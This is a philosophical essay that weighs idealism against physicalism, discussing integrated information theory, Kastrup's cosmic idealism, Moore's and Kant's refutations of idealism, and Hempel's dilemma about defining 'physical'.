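To see whether a system acts as a whole, researchers can calculate what would be lost by dividing it at its weakest point. Suppose two lamps are wired so that each is on whenever the other was on a moment earlier. If we cut the wires, we can't predict either lamp's next state from its own current state, so the pair does something that the separate lamps cannot. If each lamp simply stays as it is, the cut changes nothing, so the pair does nothing beyond what the separate lamps do. The loss from the least damaging cut is the system's integrated information, written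 φ (phi). Where several sets of parts overlap, only the set with the highest φ is conscious, according to integrated information theory.

The final step is to describe the causes and effects of every group of parts within that set, and how they overlap. Tononi and Boly claim that this structure accounts for everything about how the experience feels, and that the sum of the integrated information in all its elements, Φ, measures how much consciousness there is. The structure grows so quickly with the size of the system that nobody can calculate all of it for a brain. A system of two on-off units can have at most 3 groups with causes and effects of their own and 7 overlaps, while a system of four can have up to 15 groups and 32,767 overlaps.

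Researchers can still test some of the theory's consequences. Tononi and Boly explain that the cerebellum consists of small modules that hardly affect one another, so it can't form a large whole, while parts of the cortex have a dense grid of connections and can. In deep sleep, neurons tend to fall silent shortly after they become active, so different inputs have much the same result and φ collapses. Scientists have sent magnetic pulses into people's brains and measured the complexity of the electrical response, which was high when people were awake or dreaming and low in dreamless sleep and under dreamless anaesthesia.

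The theory is also meant to explain the quality of experience. According to the theory, the visual field feels extended because it contains countless regions that include and overlap one another. Tononi and Boly argue that a grid of neurons has a structure of causes and effects that matches these relations. This suggests that changing the connections in the grid should change how space looks, even if the amount of brain activity stays the same. In a 2017 experiment, researchers repeatedly flashed two nearby spots together to strengthen the connections between the neurons that respond to them. Afterwards, two other spots, further apart, looked closer together than before. The researchers presumed that these spots produced the same activity as before the training. Otherwise, the result would not test the theory.

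So integrated information theory explains far more about the brain than Kastrup's general claim that the brain is how experience looks. It also gives a rule for when there is one mind and when there are two. Tononi and Boly predict that if surgeons could gradually weaken the connections between the halves of a brain, one consciousness would suddenly become two.

The same rule conflicts with cosmic idealism. Ann's brain is part of the universe, so the two overlap and only one of them can be conscious. If Ann is conscious, the universe as a whole is not. Kastrup accepts that the universe can't integrate information as a brain does, because signals take too long to cross it, but he thinks raw experience doesn't require such integration. Anyone who accepts Tononi and Boly's theory will reject that last claim.

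The evidence for integrated information theory is mixed. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a test on 256 participants that compared it with a rival theory. They didn't find the lasting synchronised activity at the back of the cortex that the theory predicts, though some results also counted against the rival. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple components would be highly conscious according to the theory, and concluded that the theory was wrong. Tononi and Boly accept the calculation but don't think our intuitions about grids are reliable.

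### What does starting from experience add?

A physicalist could accept nearly all of these explanations. The explanations depend on identifying experience with a structure of causes and effects, and the predictions are the same whether a scientist starts with the experience or with the structure. Tononi and Boly even describe their basic requirement for physical existence as "simply physicalism applied to the substrate of consciousness".

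Identifying experience with a structure of causes and effects also faces the arguments raised against physicalism. Mary could learn the complete structure of causes and effects in someone's brain and still, it seems, not know what blue looks like. Tononi and Boly make a better case for space, whose parts and relations we can describe, than for colour, which they are still working on. A plain blue patch has few features besides its extent that could be matched with a structure.

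*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) considers why consciousness should belong to the set of parts with the most integrated information (Φ). If consciousness is a basic feature of the world, researchers who calculate Φ are only identifying where it already exists. This answers the worry that consciousness has to choose a set of parts, but it leaves unexplained why consciousness exists. That is a reasonable position, just as physicists can say which particles have charge without explaining why charge exists.

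The meta-problem is harder for the theory. Chalmers points out that for any system with high integrated information, there could be a computer simulation that has none but would say all the same things about consciousness. Tononi and Boly accept that an ordinary computer could do everything people do without experiencing anything. But then high integrated information doesn't seem to explain people's remarks about consciousness. This is awkward because they say evidence for the theory must ultimately come from adults who can report their experiences.

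### Does the cup really exist?

Tononi and Boly say that only conscious entities genuinely exist, and that other things, such as tables and planets, exist only for something else. This sounds like idealism, but Chalmers, discussing an earlier version of the theory, asks what status unconscious systems have, since we need them to explain how the universe behaves. If they don't exist, the theory leaves too much unexplained, as phenomenalism does, and if they do, it is much less like idealism.

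Tononi and Boly assume a real world beyond their own experience because this explains why a room is still there when they open their eyes again. So they also need the cup to explain why Ann sees blue. But they argue that people, not their neurons, cause their actions, using the principle that only what exists can cause. By the same principle, a cup that doesn't genuinely exist couldn't cause Ann to see blue. They could answer that the cup exists in a lesser sense that is enough for it to affect her. But if this lesser existence depends on conscious beings, it can't explain what happened before there were conscious beings.

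Tononi and Boly could also answer that the cup consists of minute things that each exist for themselves. In their account, every part of the world belongs to some whole, however tiny, and they call the smallest wholes "ontological dust". If the dust has a trace of experience, the theory is close to micro-idealism. But they say that the dust would not be conscious in any meaningful way, and if it has no experience at all, then some unconscious things genuinely exist. The same difficulty arises when Ann sleeps without dreaming, because something in her bed must still explain why she wakes up at seven knowing her own name.

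### Is idealism simpler?

Idealists often say that whatever their theory fails to explain, it is at least simpler than its rivals. Whether this is true depends on what we count. A theory might have few basic kinds of thing, few basic laws, or few matches between facts that it leaves unexplained:

| Theory | Basic kinds of thing | Basic laws | Unexplained matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism (experience is brain activity) | One | The laws of physics | None, if identities need no explanation |
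| Dualism | Two | The laws of physics, and laws linking brains to experience | None beyond those laws |
| Phenomenalism | One | Laws about possible experiences, which would take enormous space to state | Between each possible view of a cup and all the others |
| Yetter-Chappell's tapestry | One | The laws of physics, laws linking molecules to colours, and laws linking brains to the tapestry | Between how the cup looks from different sides, at least in part |
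| Cosmic idealism with a mind shaped like physics | One | The laws of physics | Between the universal mind's experience and each person's |

Idealists posit fewer kinds of thing than dualists do, and fewer than panpsychists who think that matter has non-mental properties as well as experience. Chalmers thinks this is a real advantage, partly because idealists need to explain only how mental things affect each other. But physicalists also posit just one kind. Kastrup says they add a second kind to experience, which is true only if experience isn't physical. In his 2017 paper on the mind-body problem, he also argues that it is simpler to treat an experience as a pattern in whatever has it, as a ripple is a pattern in water. Carrier replies that physicalists can say this too, since they think an experience is a pattern of activity in a brain.

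If we count laws, no idealist in the table does better than the physicalist, and Yetter-Chappell and the phenomenalists do worse.

Physicalists have an unexplained match between experience and brain process for every kind of experience, unless "seeing blue is this brain process" is an identity that needs no explanation. Kastrup cannot give the same reply when Ben looks at a scan of Ann's brain, because he thinks Ben's experience of the scan represents a different experience, Ann's. He therefore needs a rule for which of Ann's experiences produce which appearances for Ben. Physicalists can explain how the scan looks to Ben with the ordinary physics of scanners and light, along with whatever they say about Ben's own experience.

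Counting kinds of thing is probably the least useful of these measures. Thales thought everything was water, while nineteenth-century chemists had dozens of elements, but the chemists could explain why iron rusts and wood burns. A theory with a single kind of thing is better only if it doesn't need many extra laws and coincidences to explain the same facts.

Idealists therefore can't use simplicity as an independent argument against physicalism. They first have to show that experience isn't physical, perhaps with the arguments about Mary and zombies. If those arguments succeed, physicalism is false however simple it is, and idealists can argue that their view is simpler than dualism, which needs two kinds of thing and extra laws. If the arguments fail, physicalists need only one kind of thing too, need no more laws than idealists do, and don't have to explain how one mind could constitute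 another.

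## Is idealism incoherent?

Some critics think idealism contradicts itself, in which case it would not matter how simple it is or how much it explains. Others think it implies that we can't be mistaken about the world, or that idealists end up claiming nothing a physicalist would deny.

### Does consciousness depend on itself?

The quickest objection is about dependence:

1. According to idealists, everything that exists depends on consciousness.
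2. Consciousness exists, so it must depend on itself.
3. Nothing can depend on itself.
4. Therefore idealism is false.

The first premise misstates idealism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley (1685—1753)* defines his idealism as the claim that everything either is a mind or depends on a mind. On this definition, the blue cup on the desk depends on a mind, but a mind need not depend on another one. Physicalists likewise need to say that everything either is physical or depends on something physical. They think that strikes and toothaches depend on physical things, and nobody objects that electrons must then depend on themselves. When Chalmers says that mental facts ground all concrete facts, he presumably means that the basic mental facts ground the rest.

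The objection works better against the slogan "to be is to be perceived". If nothing can exist unperceived, then someone must perceive Ann's mind, and someone must perceive that person's mind. Either this goes on forever or some mind perceives itself. Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian Buddhist, argued that a mind cannot see itself, just as a sword cannot cut itself. A commentary published with his verses by the Tsadra Foundation gives the reply of the Mind Only (Yogacara) school, that a lamp lights itself up. Śāntideva answered that a lamp was never in the dark, so it doesn't light itself up. These comparisons don't settle much. A person can notice her own thoughts, but perhaps only by having a later thought about an earlier one.

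The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Berkeley's full formula as "to be is to be perceived (or to perceive)". According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, he added in his notebooks that to exist may also be to will, that is, to be active. Berkeley therefore did not need minds to perceive themselves, because for him a mind exists by perceiving and acting, whether or not anyone perceives it.

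This leaves Berkeley with a problem about how we know minds. *Can Berkeley Have It Both Ways*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that he gave two answers. In the *Treatise* he wrote that we can perceive a mind only by its effects, but in the *Dialogues* Philonous knows himself immediately. Perhaps the remark about effects applies mainly to other people, since Berkeley also wrote in the *Treatise* that we know our own existence by "inward feeling or reflection". In the *Dialogues*, Hylas raises a harder objection when he asks why we may believe in minds without having an idea of one, but not in matter. Philonous answers that he knows what a mind is from his own case, and that the notion of matter contradicts itself. So Berkeley's view is consistent, but his case against matter depends on showing that the notion of matter is contradictory.

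The Ayn Rand Lexicon's *Existence* quotes a related objection from the novelist Ayn Rand, that a consciousness "conscious of nothing but itself is a contradiction in terms". Ann is conscious of more than the fact that she is conscious. She sees blue, feels an ache and believes in Ben. Rand's objection is more relevant to a universal mind, which has nothing outside it to be conscious of. But someone with a headache in a dark, silent room is conscious of the headache, which is part of her own experience. To prove a contradiction, a critic must show that whatever we are conscious of is distinct from our consciousness of it.

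### Blue and the sensation of blue

Moore (1903), in *The Refutation of Idealism*, argued for exactly that. He thought that every argument for idealism relied on "to be is to be perceived", and that people accepted this only because they confused what they experience with the experience of it. His argument starts from two sensations:

1. A sensation of blue and a sensation of green have something in common, which is consciousness.
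2. They also differ, because one is of blue and the other is of green.
3. So blue is not the same thing as consciousness, or as consciousness of blue.
4. Therefore anyone who thinks that the existence of blue is the same thing as the existence of a sensation of blue contradicts herself.

Moore suggested that people miss the distinction because consciousness is "diaphanous". When Ann tries to examine her sensation of the cup, she seems to look straight through it and finds only the blue.

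Someone might accept this and still think blue is a quality of the sensation. A blue bead is made of glass and is blue, and perhaps a sensation is made of consciousness and is blue. Moore replied that this would make the sensation a blue awareness, when we need to explain an awareness *of* blue. He thought being aware of something is a unique relation, and the same one whether Ann sees a cup or thinks about Ben. If the cup were only a quality of her awareness, Ben would be too, and she would have no reason to believe in anyone but herself. But if she is aware of something distinct from her experience, then "merely to have a sensation is already to be outside that circle" of her own ideas. Moore concluded that she is as directly aware of cups as of her own sensations.

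But two things can be distinct even though one cannot exist without the other. In 1942 the philosopher C. J. Ducasse compared seeing blue to dancing a waltz. A waltz and a tango are different dances, yet a waltz exists only when someone dances it. In the same way, blue might be a way of experiencing. Moore conceded that he could not refute the claim that blue and the experience of blue always go together. He thought only that nobody would believe it after noticing the difference between them. By 1922 he was calling his paper "very confused".

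Moore's argument is a problem for Berkeley, who needs the cup's blueness to be an idea. It is less of a problem for realist idealists, who think the cup consists of experience that isn't Ann's. Moore knew that idealists could say this, but he thought they believed it only because they took what they saw to be inseparable from their own experience. Realist idealists who argue from the hard problem, or from the intrinsic nature of matter, have other reasons for believing it.

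If experience always has an object, idealists who posit a universal mind have to say what that mind's experience is of. Chalmers calls this the relationality problem. Intentionalists can answer that a sensation of blue represents blueness, an abstract property like being prime. Idealism is a thesis only about concrete things, so idealists can accept that blueness is not mental.

Chalmers thinks this answer creates a new problem. Suppose the universal mind's experience represents a world of blue cups that exist independently of any mind. If nothing exists outside the universal mind, there are no such cups, so the mind is hallucinating. An idealist could accept this, though Chalmers calls it "at least odd". She could also say that the universal mind imagines the cups, as a novelist might, without hallucinating them. Kastrup's theory fits this reply, because his universal mind has thoughts but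 no perceptions. Or she could say that the experience represents only a structure that the universal mind's world really has, or only other experiences. None of these answers is contradictory. But Chalmers points out that they give the objects of experience little role, since it seems that experience could have constituted the world just as well without having any objects.

A more radical answer is that the universal mind's experience has no object. Chalmers credits this reply to R. E. Allinson, who pointed out in 1978 that the "non-dual" traditions of Advaita Vedanta and Yogacara can give it. In these traditions, the most basic experience might be awareness without an object, or a quality without anyone's awareness of it.

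Vague anxiety may be a familiar example, because an anxious person isn't always anxious about something. But Moore could say that she is still aware of a feeling. Chalmers doubts that it is easy to make sense of experience without a relation to an object. So the answer may avoid Moore's objection only by giving up an advantage that idealists usually claim, that we know what they mean by "experience".

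### Kant's argument from time

Moore thought that Ann is aware of something outside her own mind just by seeing a cup. Kant had earlier tried to show that she could not even know the history of her own mind unless there were things outside it. Some readers of the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* had taken him for a follower of Berkeley. Brady (2018), in *Kant and The Idealists’ Reality Problem*, suggests that Kant rearranged his arguments to make the difference between their views clearer. The *Refutation of Idealism*, which he added to the second edition in 1787, was one result.

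The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Arguments* (2009) presents a reconstruction by George Dicker, which goes roughly like this:

1. I am aware that my past experiences happened in a certain order.
2. I can be aware of this only if I perceive something lasting that I can use to work out the order.
3. None of my own conscious states lasts in the right way.
4. I cannot perceive time itself.
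5. The only other candidates are lasting objects in space outside me.
6. Therefore I perceive lasting objects in space outside me.

Suppose Ann remembers her cup full of coffee and also remembers it empty. Neither memory comes with a time stamp. She may work out that the cup was full first because she knows she drank the coffee, or because it was morning and the sun was lower when the cup was full. In both cases she relies on things that last longer than her experiences.

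She doesn't always need such help. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a single memory can cover a stretch of time, so someone who remembers hearing "mad" knows that she didn't hear "dam". Dicker therefore limits the argument to experiences that we cannot order in this way, which are still most of our experiences.

A sceptic can reject the first premise. Russell observed that, for all he could prove, the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Someone who doubts that cups exist may well doubt her memories too.

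The fifth premise also seems too strong. A clock that existed only in a corner of Ann's visual field would serve her as well as a clock on the wall. Even a series of separate flashes, each showing the date and time, would be enough. Dicker can reply that we don't have such experiences. But Berkeley believed in the sun, in the sense of an orderly series of ideas, and Ann could use that series to order her memories. So the argument does not show that she needs any other kind of sun.

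Barry Stroud raised a more general objection in 1968 to arguments that start from how we think and end with how the world is. Even if Ann could not put her memories in order without believing in a lasting sun, the belief would be enough, whether or not it was true. Kant could answer that a false belief would give her the right order only by luck. But a false belief could do so reliably if something reliably gave her experiences of a regular sun. Kant would need a further premise to rule this out, perhaps that objects in space are whatever our experience requires them to be, which is itself a kind of idealism.

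Stroud later defended a more modest argument, on which anyone who thinks of the world as independent of her must also think of it as containing lasting things. This argument only connects two thoughts, and an idealist can have both. Anthony Brueckner tried to draw a stronger conclusion from a similar argument. If we can attribute beliefs to people only by supposing that they interact with independent objects, then whenever we imagine people with beliefs about such objects, we must imagine the objects too, so we could never imagine that all these people were wrong. But the encyclopedia entry suggests that these objects might still be independent only in Kant's sense, in which space itself depends on how minds represent things.

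Few idealists need to worry about Kant's argument in any case. Kim's *The Meaning of 'Refutation' in Kant's Refutation of Idealism* (2024) explains that Kant was answering the sceptical doubt he found in Descartes, which he called "problematic idealism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant's Transcendental Idealism* describes phenomenalism as compatible with the argument, at least at first sight. Mill's possibilities of sensation are supposed to be permanent, after all, and a realist idealist's sun is lasting and outside Ann. If the argument succeeds, it refutes solipsists who think they can remember their own past.

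### Can an idealist be wrong about a cup?

Ann can seem to see a cup when there isn't one, and some critics think idealists cannot say what her mistake is:

1. To be wrong about a thing is to take it to be different from how it is.
2. If a cup consists of how things appear, there is nothing apart from appearances for anyone to be wrong about.
3. Therefore, if idealism is true, nobody is ever wrong about a cup.

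Realist idealists can reject the second premise, because they think the cup consists of experience other than Ann's. When she hallucinates a cup, no such cup is there. Phenomenalists instead say that a hallucinated cup does not cohere with other possible experiences.

Coherence is enough to make sense of mistakes. The correct spelling of "cup" depends only on how people spell it, yet a child can still get it wrong. Her spelling is wrong because it differs from everyone else's, and we don't need to suppose a true spelling independent of human practice.

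The harder cases involve something that is really there. An oar looks bent when half of it is under water. In the *Dialogues*, Berkeley allows that the person who sees it is right about what she immediately perceives. She goes wrong only if she infers that the oar would also feel bent, or would look bent out of the water. Kant thought that seeing the oar as bent was already a mistake, because he counted as actual only what fits the causal laws of experience, and a bent oar doesn't. Kant's account is closer to what people usually mean by an illusion, but Berkeley can still explain why the oar doesn't need repair, since it would feel straight and look straight out of the water.

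Chalmers notes that anti-realist idealists sometimes say that physical facts depend on *normal* appearances. On this view, a cup that looks grey under an orange street lamp is really blue because it normally looks blue. But daylight and healthy eyes are physical, so anyone who defines "normal" in terms of them faces Chisholm's objection to phenomenalism.

Too few experiences may count as mistaken on Yetter-Chappell's theory, which is an unusual difficulty. Her tapestry contains the cup's appearance to every possible kind of perceiver. Suppose an eye disease makes every plain cup look striped to Ben. If a creature with naturally striped vision is possible, the tapestry already contains the striped look, and Ben seems to be seeing the cup as it is. Yetter-Chappell could leave out some perceivers, but she would then need a reason to keep bats and people with inverted colour vision.

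The most serious consequence for anti-realists is that they must deny that everyone could be mistaken in a way nobody could ever discover. If all possible experiences fitted together perfectly, a phenomenalist would say that the cups in them were real, because on this view nothing more is required for a cup to be real. A physicalist thinks everyone could still be wrong, for example if a demon were producing the experiences. Berkeley thought it an advantage of his view that it removed this sort of doubt. Denying that such mistakes are possible is not a contradiction, but most people think they understand the possibility being denied.

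### Does "mental" add anything?

Because idealists accept the same physics as physicalists, some people suspect that they are only renaming the world:

1. Idealists and physicalists expect the same observations.
2. If two theories lead us to expect the same observations, they differ only in words.
3. Therefore idealism and physicalism differ only in words.

The second premise is too strong. A surgeon might give a patient one drug that paralyses him and another that prevents him from remembering the operation. Whether he was in pain might then make no difference to anything anyone observed, during the operation or later. But the question is clearly not about words, and the patient would care a great deal about the answer.

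Even so, idealists may be claiming less than they seem to. Moore pointed out that when the idealists of his time called reality "spiritual", they meant that it was intelligent and purposeful, and that chairs and mountains were far more like us than we think. Chalmers's austere universal mind hardly thinks and may have no purposes. Korth, who thinks traditional idealists had wider aims, complains that versions of idealism like those Chalmers discusses are in effect bad versions of panpsychism. A modern idealist who drops all this has a more modest but still substantive theory. She claims that there is something it is like to be the universe, or some part of it, whereas a physicalist ordinarily thinks there was nothing it was like to be anything before there were brains.

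Physicalists have their own difficulty in saying what they mean. In 1980 Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, asked which physics they have in mind. It cannot be that of the eighteenth century, when scientists believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and today's physics will probably change too. Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor extended the question to future physics in 1990. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *Hempel’s Dilemma*, trace this history. The problem goes like this:

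1. "Physical" means either what physicists describe today or what they will describe when physics is complete.
2. If it means what they describe today, physicalism is almost certainly false, because today's physics is incomplete and partly wrong.
3. If it means what they will eventually describe, nobody knows what physicalism is.

The last possibility is especially awkward in a debate with idealists. If physicists one day listed experience among the basic properties of matter, experience would count as physical, and physicalism and idealism could both be true.

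Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, answers Hempel's dilemma by arguing that today's physics is good enough for a physicalist account of the mind. Mental processes take place in conditions that physicists already understand well, so future discoveries should not change that account. It would be surprising, for example, if research on black holes changed our account of nerve cells. But this answer assumes that physicists will need nothing new to explain experience, which critics such as Goff deny. It also covers only the mind, while physicalism is a claim about everything.

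Other philosophers, including Bas van Fraassen, treat physicalism as an attitude, a commitment to believe in whatever the best physics of the time describes. This avoids the dilemma, but an attitude cannot be true or false, so physicalism would no longer be a rival to idealism.

Dahan, in *There IS a Question of Physicalism*, argues that physicalists must make sure that physics isn't artificially broadened just to make it complete. Adding experience to its list of basic properties would presumably be an example. Some philosophers build a similar restriction into the definition of "physical", taking it to mean "non-mental". Physicalism is then the view that nothing mental is basic. This is clear enough to discuss, and it directly contradicts idealism. But it also counts neutral monists as physicalists, since they too think that nothing basic is mental.

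Firt and colleagues argue that this problem affects physicalism and any other theory that explains what we observe by a deeper structure, if scientists might later revise their account of that structure. Dualists face it too if they expect a science of the mind that could change.

Physics is unfinished, so a cosmic idealist who thinks the universal mind has the structure that physicists describe cannot yet say exactly what that structure is. But she can already say what she means by "experience", because anyone who has had a toothache has an example. Her claim that *something experiential* has the structure would still make sense if the physics changed. On this point idealists are better placed than physicalists, unless physicalists also use experience to define their view.

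We can check whether a dispute is verbal by avoiding the disputed words and seeing whether any disagreement remains. People who argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich have nothing left to argue about once they describe the bread and the sausage. If we drop "mental" and "physical", we can still ask whether there was any experience on Earth before anything was alive. Kastrup would say yes, and most physicalists would say no.

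This question does not separate every idealist from every physicalist. Pelczar agrees with physicalists that there may have been no experience then, but disagrees about whether the molten rock was anything more than a potential for experience. That disagreement is not obviously verbal, since it affects whether the rock can explain why the potentials fit together. But suppose a physicalist says that matter has a hidden nature she cannot describe, and a cosmic idealist says that this nature is an experience unlike any the physicalist can imagine. Unless the idealist claims that there is something it is like to have that nature, they disagree only about what to call it.
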